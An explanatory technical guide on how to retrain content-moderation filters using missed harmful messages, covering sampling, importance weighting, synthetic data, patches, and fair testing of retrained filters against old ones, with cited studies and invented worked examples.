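OpenAI's 2022 pipeline is still a useful example of how to mix random and targeted labelling. In each round, Markov and colleagues drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored the messages with their latest model. Three samplers then selected messages for labelling in parallel. The first selected at random from the whole sample, the second selected at random from messages that scored above a threshold for some category of harm, and the third selected the messages with scores closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

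The team then pooled the selections, grouped them by certain metadata, and reweighted each group in proportion to the square root of its size. If one group has 10,000 messages and another has 100, the larger group gets ten times the weight instead of a hundred times. This makes the training set more varied but also distorts it, and the team has to record the distortion if it wants to undo it later.

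Markov and colleagues measured what the targeted samplers added by running the procedure twice, once with all three samplers and once with random sampling alone. Both runs started from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they trained a model, scored 500,000 production samples with it, labelled about 2,000 of them and added those to the training set.

About 40% of the messages that the three samplers chose were harmful, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. The share of hateful messages with threats rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, a 22-fold increase and the largest for any category. Self-harm rose from 0.09% to 1.85%. (The 0.04% in the paper's introduction is lower, but at either rate 2,000 random labels contain one or two examples, while the three samplers found about 37.)

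The resulting models also improved faster, by up to a factor of ten in rare categories. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect ranking. The figures for rare categories may be unreliable because the validation set had only about 5,500 production samples. If those were a random sample, only about five involved self-harm.

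The increases also count all harmful messages, including those the current model already catches, and a sampler that selects high scores mostly returns those. An indirect threat that scores 0.02 is neither high-scoring nor uncertain, so only the random sampler can select it, and it rarely will. In the invented passed traffic, labeling 2,000 random messages per round would find about one miss every two or three rounds. The random slice is still worth keeping because it supplies ordinary harmless text and gives every message some chance of selection. The team should set part of it aside for testing before training on the rest.

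### Weight each message by its chance of selection

With the chances on record, the team can apply the same weights in training as in the audit estimate. Training then minimises

$$\hat L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\ell_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on message $i$ (a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability), $\pi_i$ is the message's chance of selection and $N$ is the total number of messages. In the invented example, the weights of the 11,000 flagged and audited messages add up to 1,000,000, the day's traffic.

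Large weights make training unstable. About one audit in five finds a miss outside the top 1%, and that message has more weight than the 75 misses expected from the top 1% combined. If its label is wrong, a harmless message becomes the most influential example of harm in the set.

The usual remedy is to cap the weights, which is called clipping. With a cap of 20, the unusual miss counts for 20 instead of 198, but so does every other message from outside the top 1%, so that traffic has only about a tenth of its proper influence. Clipping makes the results steadier but biases them towards messages that the second model scored as suspicious. Pooling audits is slower but avoids this bias. Over 30 days, the team could expect about eight misses from outside the top 1%, so no single miss would dominate.

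Neither method can correct for cases that had no chance of being selected, so if the audit skips a language that the reviewers can't read, the team has to start sampling cases in that language.

Weights matter less if the model is very flexible. The audit selects messages by content alone, so a model that could fit every kind of message perfectly would learn the same probabilities with or without weights. Weights matter more when a model has to do worse on one kind of message to do better on another, or when selection depends on the label, as it does with user reports.

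Experiments with neural networks suggest that weights can also lose their effect during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tried weights from 256:1 to 1:256 on several tasks and network types. The weights had a clear effect early on, but after enough passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical account of this fading, which happens when a network can separate its training data perfectly.

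A short calculation shows roughly why. Let $m$ be the log-odds that the model gives to the correct label. When $m$ is large, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight of $w$ changes it to

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}$$

So a weight of 198 has the same effect as lowering the log-odds by 5.3. This shift is large when a typical $m$ is 2, but not when the network has fitted every example and $m$ has reached 50.

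Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect of importance weights, while dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting, did not. This makes importance weights awkward to use, since their influence depends on an unrelated setting. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also mentions batch normalisation as a partial remedy and illustrates the effect of stopping training early. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), agreed with the original results, using two-dimensional toy data and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

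Training a filter often involves only a few passes through the data, so the weights on the training examples may still matter when training ends. Markov and colleagues made at most three passes. The invented team could train one filter with weights and one without, then compare them on a random audit. It needs weights for that comparison anyway, to calculate recall from a weighted sample. Their effect doesn't fade in that calculation because it involves no training.

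### Label some messages that the filter would pass

Without an audit, the team would get labels only for flagged messages. Theorists call this one-sided feedback "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which a learner looks at apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner only finds out about the apples it tastes.

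People read their inbox but often never check the spam folder, so they don't see the spam filter's false alarms. At the invented service, reviewers check every flag, so they see the false alarms but not the missed cases. Credit-card fraud, an example in *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021), is closer to this service, because the company gets immediate information about a transaction only by investigating it. A service that blocks messages without review is more like the spam filter, so its team needs to sample the blocked messages as well.

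Grant and Leslie set the cost of investigating a harmless transaction at 1. If investigating a fraudulent one also costs 1 and missing it costs $C$, investigating is worthwhile when the probability of fraud is above $1/C$. Suppose a missed harmful message costs the invented service as much as 1,000 reviews, and reviewers can stop a message before it reaches anyone. Reviewing the top 1% is then easily worthwhile, since about 1.5% of those messages are harmful. In the rest of the passed traffic, finding one miss takes nearly 20,000 reviews, so those reviews are only worthwhile for improving the next filter.

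The team can also label stored messages after delivery, as in an audit. This doesn't delay any messages, but it still takes reviewers' time, and nearly all the messages they read are private and harmless.

The classic remedy for apple tasting is random exploration. Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, use a rule from the original work on the problem, which checks an item that the model would normally leave unchecked with probability

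$$\sqrt{\frac{m+1}{t}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of mistakes found so far and $t$ is the number of items checked. The rate falls when checks find no mistakes and rises when they find some.

For a rare harm, this rule requires a lot of reviewing for each miss found. If the invented team applied it to passed traffic alone and kept the same filter, the review rate would settle at about 1.4%, the square root of the harm rate. Reviewers would read about 14,000 passed messages a day, on top of 1,000 flagged ones, to find about three misses.

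The theoretical guarantee is weak here too. Suppose a learner that saw every label would make at most $M_+$ false alarms and $M_-$ misses over $T$ messages, and some classifier of the kind it considers would make no mistakes at all. Raman and colleagues give the limit on the expected number of mistakes with random exploration as

$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$$

If $M_+$ and $M_-$ are both 100, this limit comes to 20,100 mistakes in one day of the invented traffic. A filter that flagged nothing would make 1,000. The limit grows with the square root of the traffic, so it eventually falls below the total for that filter, but only after about 400 days. Counting every mistake equally overstates the harm of exploration, since an unnecessary review usually does less damage than a miss. Practical results have also been mixed. In a 2007 experiment on spam, Sculley found the original random method less effective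 than "greedy" learning, which uses whatever labels come in without exploring.

Exploration can also be deterministic. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gave the first widely applicable deterministic method and showed that the method can learn whatever a random one can if some classifier in the class is perfect, though it makes more mistakes in the worst case. Random selection also helps a filter team by giving each message the known, nonzero chance of selection that weighting requires.

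Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, proved that greedy learning can get stuck permanently. In their example, one type of case makes up a tenth of the data and has no features in common with the rest. Its true value is slightly above the cutoff, but an unlucky starting sample leads the model to put it slightly below. The model then never flags that type, so it gets no further labels for it and repeats the mistake for as long as it runs. (The proof concerns borderline cases. A type far above the cutoff would need a much unluckier start.)

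Their remedy is to explore where the model has seen few similar cases. It flags a case when

$$\mu(x^\top\hat\beta)+\rho\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1}x}>c$$

where $\mu(x^\top\hat\beta)$ is the model's prediction, $c$ is the cutoff and $\rho$ sets how much to explore. The matrix $A$ summarises the features of the examples labelled so far. The square root is large for a case unlike any of them and shrinks as labels for similar cases arrive.

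Jiang and colleagues compared this method with greedy learning and five simpler ways to explore, using ten datasets on subjects such as income, credit and recidivism. The loss for each wrong decision was the distance between the cutoff and the case's true expected value, which they estimated with a model fitted to the full dataset. The new method had the lowest total loss in 33 of the 40 comparisons in their main results. With linear regression on a bank's marketing data, its loss was 75, compared with 164 for greedy learning. With logistic regression on the same data and cutoff, all seven methods had losses between 23.2 and 23.3.

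The simplest explorer did surprisingly well. It added the same bonus to every prediction and shrank the bonus over time, which is equivalent to temporarily lowering the threshold. On the bank data with linear regression, its loss was 86. So a team could get some of the benefit by sending reviewers the messages just below the threshold, although this won't find missed cases that score near zero.

None of this transfers directly to a content filter. Between 30% and 50% of the cases in those comparisons were above the cutoff, whereas 0.1% of the invented traffic is harmful. The researchers also tuned the strength of each exploring method on each dataset, which can only help that method's results, and left neural networks to future work.

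Brantley and colleagues used random exploration on a problem closer to a filter team's. They trained a classifier to predict when an expert would disagree with a cheap rule-based labeller, as a team might predict when a reviewer would overrule the filter. On three language tasks with a simulated expert, this method needed significantly fewer expert labels and was about as accurate or more accurate. When disagreements were rare, they had to adjust the exploration rule to ask the expert more often.

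The invented team could reasonably give most of its extra review time to the top 1% of messages and a fixed share to random messages from the rest. An extra 1,000 reviews a day would find about 15 misses a day in the top 1%, but only one every 20 days in the rest.

### Decide how much old data to keep

The team can train a new model on all its data or continue training the current filter on new misses. In each round of their experiment, Markov and colleagues trained a new model on all the data accumulated so far. DAgger, a method that Brantley and colleagues build on, also trains on all the old and newly labelled situations after each round. It is for systems whose decisions affect which situations they encounter next.

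In 30 days, the hypothetical team would collect 24,000 confirmed flags and 1,500 known misses. Training on all of them equally might produce a filter much like the old one, because only 6% of the harmful examples would be misses. If the team instead continued training the old filter on the misses alone, the filter could lose much of what it had learned.

Replay is a compromise that mixes new and old examples in every training batch. The team might take half the harmful examples in each batch from the known misses and half from confirmed flags, then add harmless examples from the audit and false alarms. This deliberately distorts the proportions, so the team would have to reset the threshold afterwards.

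*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) gives a small example of how continued training can go wrong. The researchers simulated a wave of disinformation in traffic filtered by Llama Guard 3, then fine-tuned the classifier on 480 labelled items, mixed in the same proportions as the traffic at that point. Over five training runs, recall rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points, but in four of them the classifier blocked more harmless items than the researchers' standard allowed. The training set wasn't made up only of misses, so including ordinary traffic doesn't guarantee that false alarms stay acceptably low.

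Keeping everything has drawbacks too. Privacy rules may require a service to delete old messages, and old labels may follow an old policy. If a service starts blocking borderline cybersecurity requests, as Anthropic decided to do, any such requests previously labelled harmless would pull a retrained filter back towards the old policy unless someone relabelled them.

### Choose between real misses and generated variants

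With only 20 known indirect misses a day, the invented team may want a language model to write more. OpenAI's results suggest that whether this helps depends on how the new examples are labelled. For rare categories, Markov and colleagues gave a model a few real harmful examples, had it write similar ones and sent these for labelling, which clearly helped. In another test, they generated twice as many examples as their whole labelled dataset contained and labelled each one harmful if its prompt had asked for harmful text. Adding this data made the filter worse. They suspected that wrong labels were the cause, and noted that earlier studies reporting benefits had often started with very little real data.

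They also compared three training sets. The first had about 90,000 public examples, the second added 69,000 curated synthetic examples, and the third also added 60,000 labelled production samples. The table gives the AUPRC on production traffic.

| Category | Public data | With synthetic examples | With production samples as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful content with threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
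| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Production samples helped far more than synthetic ones, though the comparison isn't entirely fair. Much of the synthetic set came from templates designed to stop the filter from treating any mention of certain groups as hateful. There was little reason to expect it to help with self-harm, and it did improve the results for hate.

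Unlabelled traffic can help a little when a team has no production labels. Markov and colleagues trained a model on public data while penalising internal features that distinguished public text from production text. This raised the AUPRC for self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281. Once they had labelled production samples, the same technique raised the self-harm score only from 0.621 to 0.632 and slightly lowered the AUPRC for hateful content.

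Anthropic has since relied much more heavily on generated data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. For example, explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, but purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model wrote requests and answers for each topic, which were then paraphrased, translated and disguised with known attack techniques. Another model invented new attacks. The harmless examples also included text from outside contractors, but none from production traffic.

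The classifiers blocked more than 95% of held-out attacks, while the chatbot alone refused 14%. The classifiers also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The attacks came from an automated evaluation, so the 95% doesn't measure recall on what real users send.

These results don't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's. By 2025, language models wrote better text, and Anthropic's rules covered a much narrower subject than all hate, violence and sexual content. The coverage of a dataset built this way depends on what the rule writers thought of, not on the old filter's blind spots. Known misses can show the writers what they left out.

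The invented team could generate variants of each real miss, check the labels on a sample, and generate harmless messages in the same style so that the style appears under both labels. It should also divide each miss's weight among its variants. If one threat produced 50 variants and each counted in full, that threat would outweigh all the day's other known misses combined.

### Consider a patch instead of retraining

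Some misses don't justify a new filter. If people start selling something illegal under a code word, a handwritten rule that flags the word can be running the same day. The rule will also flag innocent uses of the word, and it won't catch the next code word, so it suits narrow and urgent cases.

Sandoval and Topcu's method corrects the filter's decisions without changing the filter. They train two probes on the filter's internal activations, one to estimate how likely a "safe" verdict is to be wrong and the other to do the same for "unsafe" verdicts. The system reverses any verdict that is more likely wrong than right. The team can change its policy by labelling examples under the new rules and retraining the probes.

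In one test, the researchers added a policy clause that prohibited a chatbot from even agreeing to help with a harmful request. Two of their three filters had not been trained on this clause. On one of the two datasets, the probes raised recall on the new clause to within 1.8 percentage points of recall on the clauses those filters had been trained on.

Across three filters and two datasets, the probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the filters had missed. With the probes, the share of harmless items blocked on one dataset fell from 12.0% to 6.7% for WildGuard but rose from 4.9% to 8.0% for Llama Guard 3. An increase of that size at the invented service would block about 31,000 more harmless messages a day to catch at most 200 misses. The team would need a much stricter cutoff for reversing verdicts, which would catch fewer misses.

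The probes also don't remove the selection problem, because they need labelled examples from the passed traffic to learn which "safe" verdicts are wrong. In the experiments, a language model that mostly agreed with human labels had labelled everything, whereas the invented team has only the labels from its audit. The team would also need access to the filter's internal activations. Probes that used only the filter's score caught fewer misses in every comparison, because a filter is often confident about the items it misses.

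To test the method as a substitute for retraining, Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 episodes in which a new category of harm entered the traffic. Updating the probes was enough in 79 of them, with a median of 600 labels. The researchers counted an update as enough if neither recall nor the share of harmless items blocked got worse by more than five percentage points compared with before the change. Recall on the new mix of traffic improved in only 44 of the 79. In 13 episodes, updating the probes could not meet the standard even with all the labelled data available, which left fine-tuning the filter as the last resort. They tried this in one episode, the wave of disinformation, and the fine-tuned filter with newly trained probes met the original standard in all five runs.

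Another approach is to store labelled examples for the filter to consult. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) built such a system at Meta, described in *Class-RAG*. For each new message, it finds the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones in a library, then gives all four to a language model along with the message. They estimate that a library update takes effect in minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining.

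Adding 1,691 examples to the library in Meta's system raised its AUPRC from 0.229 to 0.791 on image-generation prompts unlike its training data. When the researchers disguised the prompts with typos, extra punctuation and similar tricks, its average AUPRC rose from 0.235 to 0.677, and the first 212 examples accounted for about 60% of that gain. The added examples came from the same collections as the test prompts, so the result shows how well the library handles more cases of a known kind of harm, not how well it would handle a new kind.

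Chen and colleagues also reversed every label in the library to see whether the model would follow the new labels. It changed its verdict to "unsafe" for over 99% of the safe prompts, but to "safe" for only 12% of the unsafe ones. They attributed the difference to the safety training of the underlying language model. Such a library can therefore patch misses quickly but is much less useful for fixing false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly confirms a harmless message as a miss and adds it to the library, the system will probably start flagging similar messages.

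While a patch is in place, the team should keep recording the original filter's score and verdict. Otherwise, messages that the patch catches will look like the filter's own detections in the next training set, and the team won't know which misses would return if it removed the patch.

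## Testing the retrained filter before it replaces the old one

The most common mistake in testing a retrained filter is to score it on the harmful messages that the old filter missed. The old filter passed all of these messages, so it scores zero, and any new filter that catches even one will look like an improvement.

The old filter catches 760 of the invented service's 800 blunt messages and misses 40. Suppose a second filter also catches 95% of blunt messages, and its errors are unrelated to the old filter's. It will catch 38 of the 40 old misses, so recall on the test will appear to rise from 0% to 95%. But it will also miss 38 of the 760 messages that the old filter caught. Both filters catch 760 messages in total, so recall across all 800 is unchanged. A filter that caught only half of all blunt messages would still appear to gain 50 points.

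Keeping the test cases out of the training data stops the new filter from memorising the answers, but the old filter's errors still determined which cases went into the test.

Language researchers had a similar problem when they made benchmarks harder by removing the questions that some model found easy. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this method on four test sets with 18 different models. Scores fell for nearly all models, but they fell disproportionately for a model built on the same base as the one used to select the questions. The ranking of the models also changed depending on which model was used for selection. Human annotators disagreed more often on the remaining questions, so the comparisons depended heavily on disputed labels. Comparisons based on a collection of known misses are likely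 to depend on disputed labels too.

Testing the retrained filter on known misses is still useful for checking that retraining fixed the problems people reported, but the result can't be used to compare the new filter with the old one.

### Lost and gained detections

A fair comparison runs both filters on the same messages, including those that the old filter caught. A lost detection is a harmful message that only the old filter catches, and a gained detection is one that only the new filter catches. With $L$ lost and $G$ gained,

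$$TP_{\text{new}} = TP_{\text{old}} - L + G$$

Suppose the hypothetical team retrains its filter and sets the threshold so that the new filter flags 200 harmless messages a day, the same number as the old one.

| Invented example, one day | Both flag | Only old flags | Only new flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, bluntly worded | 700 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful, indirectly worded | 35 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
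| All harmful messages | 735 | 65 | 125 | 75 |
| Harmless | 120 | 80 | 80 | 998,720 |

The new filter catches $800-65+125=860$ harmful messages, so recall rises from 80% to 86%. Recall rises from 20% to 70% on indirect messages but falls from 95% to 90% on blunt ones. The new filter misses sixty blunt messages a day that the old one would have caught, which may or may not be acceptable.

The team would get two different wrong answers by comparing the filters on its existing labels. If the 50 known misses are typical of their kinds, the new filter catches about 28 of them, or 56%, and the old one catches none. On all 850 labeled harmful messages (the 800 confirmed flags and the 50 known misses), the new filter catches about 763, or 90%, and the old one catches 94%.

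The old and new filters need the same false alarm rate for a fair comparison of recall, because retraining shifts the scores. A filter retrained on many missed cases may score every message higher. At the old threshold, it would then flag more messages of every kind, and its recall would rise even if it were no better at ranking harmful messages above harmless ones.

Losses like these are common enough to have a general name in machine learning. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flip" for an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. For a filter, the term covers new false alarms as well as lost detections.

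*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) measured negative flips in detectors updated every three months. With the worst methods, 3% to 6% of malware went from detected to missed in an average update. On one dataset, when a small neural network was trained only on each quarter's new apps, 3.2% of malware flipped this way and recall was 84.0%. Training on all the old and new data together cut the flips to 1.2% and raised recall to 87.1%, which is a good reason to keep old examples if possible.

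Like Karne, they tried a distillation penalty. Used without any old data, it cut the flips to 1.1%, but recall fell to 83.7%. The penalty was 50% stronger on examples the old model had got right, but it still applied to the old model's errors. A team that retrains on misses would do better to exclude those errors from the penalty, since the new filter should disagree with the old one on those examples.

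### Comparing filters without finding every miss

Counting lost and gained detections takes surprisingly few labels. The old filter's flags already have labels, so the invented team only has to review the 205 messages that the new filter alone flags. It doesn't need to know how many harmful messages there are in total. If that number is $H$, the new filter's recall relative to the old one's is

$$\frac{TP_{\text{new}}/H}{TP_{\text{old}}/H}=\frac{TP_{\text{new}}}{TP_{\text{old}}}=\frac{860}{800}=1.075$$

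Medical researchers compare screening tests in much the same way, because they can't justify an invasive examination for everyone who tests negative. Such trials can estimate the ratio of two tests' sensitivities but not either sensitivity itself (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021, *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*).

*Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* went further and reported absolute figures, on the grounds that a woman with three negative tests had almost no chance of having the disease. A filter team can't make the same argument, because filters often miss the same cases. If the invented team assumed that its two filters had together found every case, it would calculate the new filter's recall as 860/925, or 93%.

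The uncertainty in the comparison comes from the messages on which the filters disagree. The difference $G-L$ has a standard error of about $\sqrt{G+L}$, so the gain in the invented example is 60 messages, give or take 27. This treats the messages as independent. If one person sent 40 of them, the real uncertainty is larger.

A release rule can account for this uncertainty. In a non-inferiority test, the team chooses the largest loss it would accept and releases the new filter only if the data rule out anything worse. van de Ven and colleagues ran simulations in which the new test had to show at least 90% or 95% of the old one's sensitivity. In our invented example, the new filter catches 720 blunt messages and the old one caught 760, a ratio of 0.95 with a range of about 0.92 to 0.97. Because the low end of that range is above 0.90 but below 0.95, the new filter would pass at 90% and fail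 at 95%, even though its overall recall went up.

### When recall rises and detections disappear

In *STRAL* (2026, revised October), Ndichu, Ozawa and colleagues count lost and gained detections in a system that screens security alerts, not content. Intrusion detectors raise more alerts than analysts can read, so a classifier picks the ones worth reading. STRAL monitors the classifier's scores for sudden changes. When it detects one, it requests labels for up to 50 recent alerts, half with scores close to the threshold and half with the highest scores. It then continues training the classifier on only the newly labeled alerts.

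One test used a stream of 845,380 network alerts, of which 16,077 were important. The original classifier caught 36.11% of the important alerts, and the updated one caught 40.29%. But the updated classifier missed 2,328 (40.1%) of the 5,805 important alerts the original had caught, while catching 3,000 that the original had missed. False positives rose by 151.2%, from 1,400 to 3,517. Because the threshold stayed fixed, the classifiers weren't compared at equal false alarm rates, and some of the extra recall may have come from flagging more alerts.

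Most of the losses were among alerts raised by detection rules that had appeared in the original training data. Recall on these alerts fell from 52% to 47%, while recall on the rest rose from 18% to 32%. This looks like forgetting, which would be unsurprising when each update uses only the latest labels, but Ndichu and colleagues caution that the breakdown doesn't establish a cause. On four other samples of the same data, the retrained filter lost a smaller share of the original detections, between 19% and 34%.

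A simpler schedule, updating after every 10,000 alerts with randomly chosen labels, worked better than STRAL on this stream. Both used 2,000 labels. The simpler schedule reached 44.70% recall, lost only 835 detections, and produced fewer false positives.

### Why old labels can't vouch for new traffic

STRAL has an optional acceptance rule called Guard. Before an update goes live, Guard runs the current classifier and the candidate on a store of previously labeled alerts. The store starts with up to 2,000 important alerts from the original training data and 5,000 unimportant ones, and it grows as new labels arrive. Guard accepts the candidate only if recall on the store doesn't fall and the false positive rate doesn't rise.

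On the network alerts, Guard rejected all 71 candidates, so the classifier never changed. The run used 3,550 labels, compared with 2,000 without Guard, partly because the unguarded version reached its size limit and stopped requesting labels. On the full stream of 8.45 million alerts, Guard accepted one of 511 candidates and used 25,550 labels. That update gained 1,935 detections and lost none.

One possible reason for so many rejections is that the original classifier was trained on the store's first important alerts. Testing on those alerts therefore favours the old model, while testing on the alerts it missed puts it at a disadvantage.

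Guard also accepted some harmful updates. On another stream, it accepted seven updates that together cut false positives from 522 to 471 but lost two detections and gained none. With a different type of classifier on the network alerts, the guarded version lost 85 detections and gained 60.

A store of old labels can only test a candidate on the kinds of cases somebody has already labelled. Like OpenAI's targeted samplers, STRAL rarely requests labels for anything that scores near zero. Guard also measures only total recall, so a candidate that loses ten old detections and gains ten others passes. The invented team's equivalent store would hold its confirmed flags and known misses, which include far too few indirect threats.

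### Hold out whole families of misses

Many misses are closely related, such as messages from one spam campaign or variants that a language model wrote from one real miss. Suppose 300 of the example team's 600 known indirect misses from the past month belong to one campaign that reuses a sentence with small changes. If the team sets aside a random fifth of the misses for testing, about 60 of the campaign's messages end up in the test and 240 in the training data. The new filter could catch all 60 by memorizing the sentence.

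The remedy is to keep each family entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this with whole datasets of prompts to test classifiers for malicious prompts, training on all but one dataset, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. It also compares the results with those from leaving out a category of attack. A filter team could do the same with campaigns and discovery channels, for instance by training without any user reports and testing on them. The number of families then matters more than the number of messages, because 600 misses from 12 families are closer to 12 independent tests than to 600.

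Testing on later traffic is a similar safeguard. Ghiani and colleagues found that, in a second malware dataset, a detector trained on all the data so far averaged 92% recall on current and earlier periods but 71% on current and later ones.

Uber also keeps related cases together when its engineers update the filters on customer-facing chatbots, as *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes. These filters use a language model that checks each message against lists of what the chatbot should and shouldn't handle. The engineers mostly edit the lists instead of retraining the model, but the same precautions apply. An update has to pass on three separate sets of examples: clear-cut cases, attacks and a sample of live traffic.

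Their published figures are less convincing than their procedure. The first version of the lists scored 92.4% on one half of a benchmark, and a revised version scored 96.0% on the other half. Because the two versions were tested on different messages, some of the gain could come from the messages themselves. The scores also don't show which messages the first version caught and the revision missed.

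### Use a judge that hasn't seen the verdict

Uber uses a stronger language model to judge live messages that have no label. Uber gives this model the conversation and the chatbot's rules but not the filter's decision, which might bias its judgment. Independent reviewers then check the cases where the model and the filter disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree.

Reviewing the messages on which the judge and filter agree rarely turns up errors, but skipping them can make the filter's recall look too high. Suppose the invented team skips them, and its judge flags 60% of the 140 harmful messages that the new filter passes. Reviewers confirm those 84 misses but never see the other 56, which the judge also missed. The new filter's recall then appears to be 860/944, or 91%, instead of 86%.

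In its statistical guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, warns against checking only the cases where two tests disagree. It says this can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. Unbiased estimates require checking at least some of the agreements against a trustworthy standard. The FDA also objects to judging a new test by a procedure that uses the new test's own result, and the same objection applies to a judge that is shown the filter's verdict. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also reports that researchers generally advise against relying on disagreements alone.

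### Reset the threshold on fresh harmless traffic

The new filter needs its own threshold, and the team should choose it using recent messages left out of training. The invented team can run the new filter over a day's stored traffic and review messages from the highest score down until it has found 200 harmless ones. That takes 1,060 labels, and the team already has 855 of them because the old filter flagged those messages too.

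Setting the new filter's threshold requires labeled traffic, because ordinary traffic can't be assumed harmless. A threshold that flagged 0.02% of all messages would flag only 200 a day. With 1,000 harmful messages in each day's traffic, the filter's recall could never exceed 20%.

The threshold also needs to be tested on data from later days. Ndichu and colleagues set theirs to allow at most 1,000 false positives per million unimportant alerts, but on the later network alerts, the original classifier produced 1,688 per million.

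Some classifiers give many items the same score, so no threshold can achieve an exact rate. On the full set of network alerts, the limit was 1,192 flagged unimportant calibration alerts. The chosen threshold flagged 87, but the next lower one would have flagged 4,142. To compare two filters at equal rates, a team might have to choose at random which messages with tied scores to flag.

### Run the new filter without enforcement

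In a trial run, often called shadow mode, the new filter scores live traffic while the old one still makes the decisions. The team gets both filters' results on the same messages without putting anyone at extra risk. Uber runs each update this way on a sample of traffic, then enforces it for a limited share before the full release, keeping the previous version ready to restore. Pal and colleagues stress that the disagreement rate between the old and new versions isn't an error rate, because either could be wrong.

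A shadow trial can't show how people will respond when the new filter starts blocking them. If the new filter reads a chatbot's answers, the trial also can't test it on requests that the old filter blocks before the chatbot replies, because there is no answer to score.

Limited enforcement fills some of these gaps, but comparing the harm found in two groups of users can be misleading. Van de Ven and colleagues discuss a cervical screening trial in which more women, possibly including more of those at high risk, withdrew from the group with the more burdensome test. On a platform, someone blocked by the new filter might open another account and be assigned to the old filter's group. Running both filters on everyone's messages avoids this problem, even if only one of them can block.

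The team needs a new random audit to estimate the new filter's actual recall, because misses from earlier audits may have gone into the training data and the traffic may have changed. If the team samples messages that both filters pass, it can estimate recall for both from the same labels. At the sample sizes worked out earlier, the audit could take a month or more, so the team may have to base the release decision on the relative comparison.

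### Replace the old filter or keep both

If the invented team kept the old filter running and blocked whatever either filter flagged, it would recover the 65 lost detections but add 80 false alarms. It could instead use only the new filter and lower its threshold until that added 80 false alarms. To compare the two options, the team can review the messages just below the new filter's current threshold, from the highest score down, until it has found 80 harmless ones. If it also finds more than 65 harmful messages, the new filter alone with a lower threshold is better. If it finds fewer, using both filters is better, provided the service can tolerate 280 false alarms a day.

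With a fixed budget of 200, the team would have to raise both thresholds until the pair together flagged 200 harmless messages. It is far from certain that the pair would then catch more than the 860 that the new filter catches alone, since Karne's stacked filters mostly did worse than the best single filter once they shared a budget. An old filter and its successor might complement each other better if one is strong on blunt messages and the other on indirect ones. But they might also miss more of the same messages, especially if the successor started from the old filter's weights.

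The counts in *STRAL* show that combining classifiers can look misleadingly good without a shared budget. Flagging every alert that either the original or the updated classifier flagged would have caught 8,805 of the 16,077 important alerts (55%), compared with 36% and 40% separately. But it would also have produced 4,322 false positives, about three times as many as the original alone. In the same experiments, a single classifier updated only with labels for the highest-scoring alerts caught 50% with about 3,900 false positives.

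The table assumes that the team has compared both filters on the same recent messages, within the same false alarm budget.

| Result of the trial | Decision |
|---|---|
| Recall rises, and losses in every serious category stay within the agreed margin | Replace the old filter, but keep it ready to restore |
| Recall rises, but losses in a serious category exceed the margin | Keep the old filter, add more examples of that category and retrain |
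| The pair catches more than the new filter alone, and losses stay within the margin | Run both |
| The new filter improves only on families it trained on | Keep the old filter, patch urgent cases and collect more varied misses |
| The range of uncertainty includes an unacceptable loss | Extend the trial |

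## What happens over many rounds of retraining

A team that keeps retraining on the misses it finds can expect recall to keep rising, but mostly for the kinds of harm that people already report. How much this matters depends on whether senders move towards harms that people don't report.

### Five rounds at the invented service

The calculation starts again from the original filter, which misses 5% of blunt messages and 80% of indirect ones. Users report 75% of the blunt misses and 12.5% of the indirect ones. Write $m_t$ for the miss rate of one kind after $t$ rounds of retraining, and $d$ for the share of its misses that users report. Assume that each round removes a fraction $d/2$ of the remaining miss rate:

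$$m_{t+1}=m_t\left(1-\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

Each round then multiplies the blunt miss rate by 0.625 and the indirect one by 0.9375.

| Invented example, one day | Blunt misses | Indirect misses | True recall | Known misses | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 40 | 160 | 80.0% | 50 | 94.1% |
| After round 1 | 25 | 150 | 82.5% | 38 | 95.7% |
| After round 2 | 16 | 141 | 84.4% | 29 | 96.6% |
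| After round 3 | 10 | 132 | 85.8% | 24 | 97.3% |
| After round 4 | 6 | 124 | 87.0% | 20 | 97.8% |
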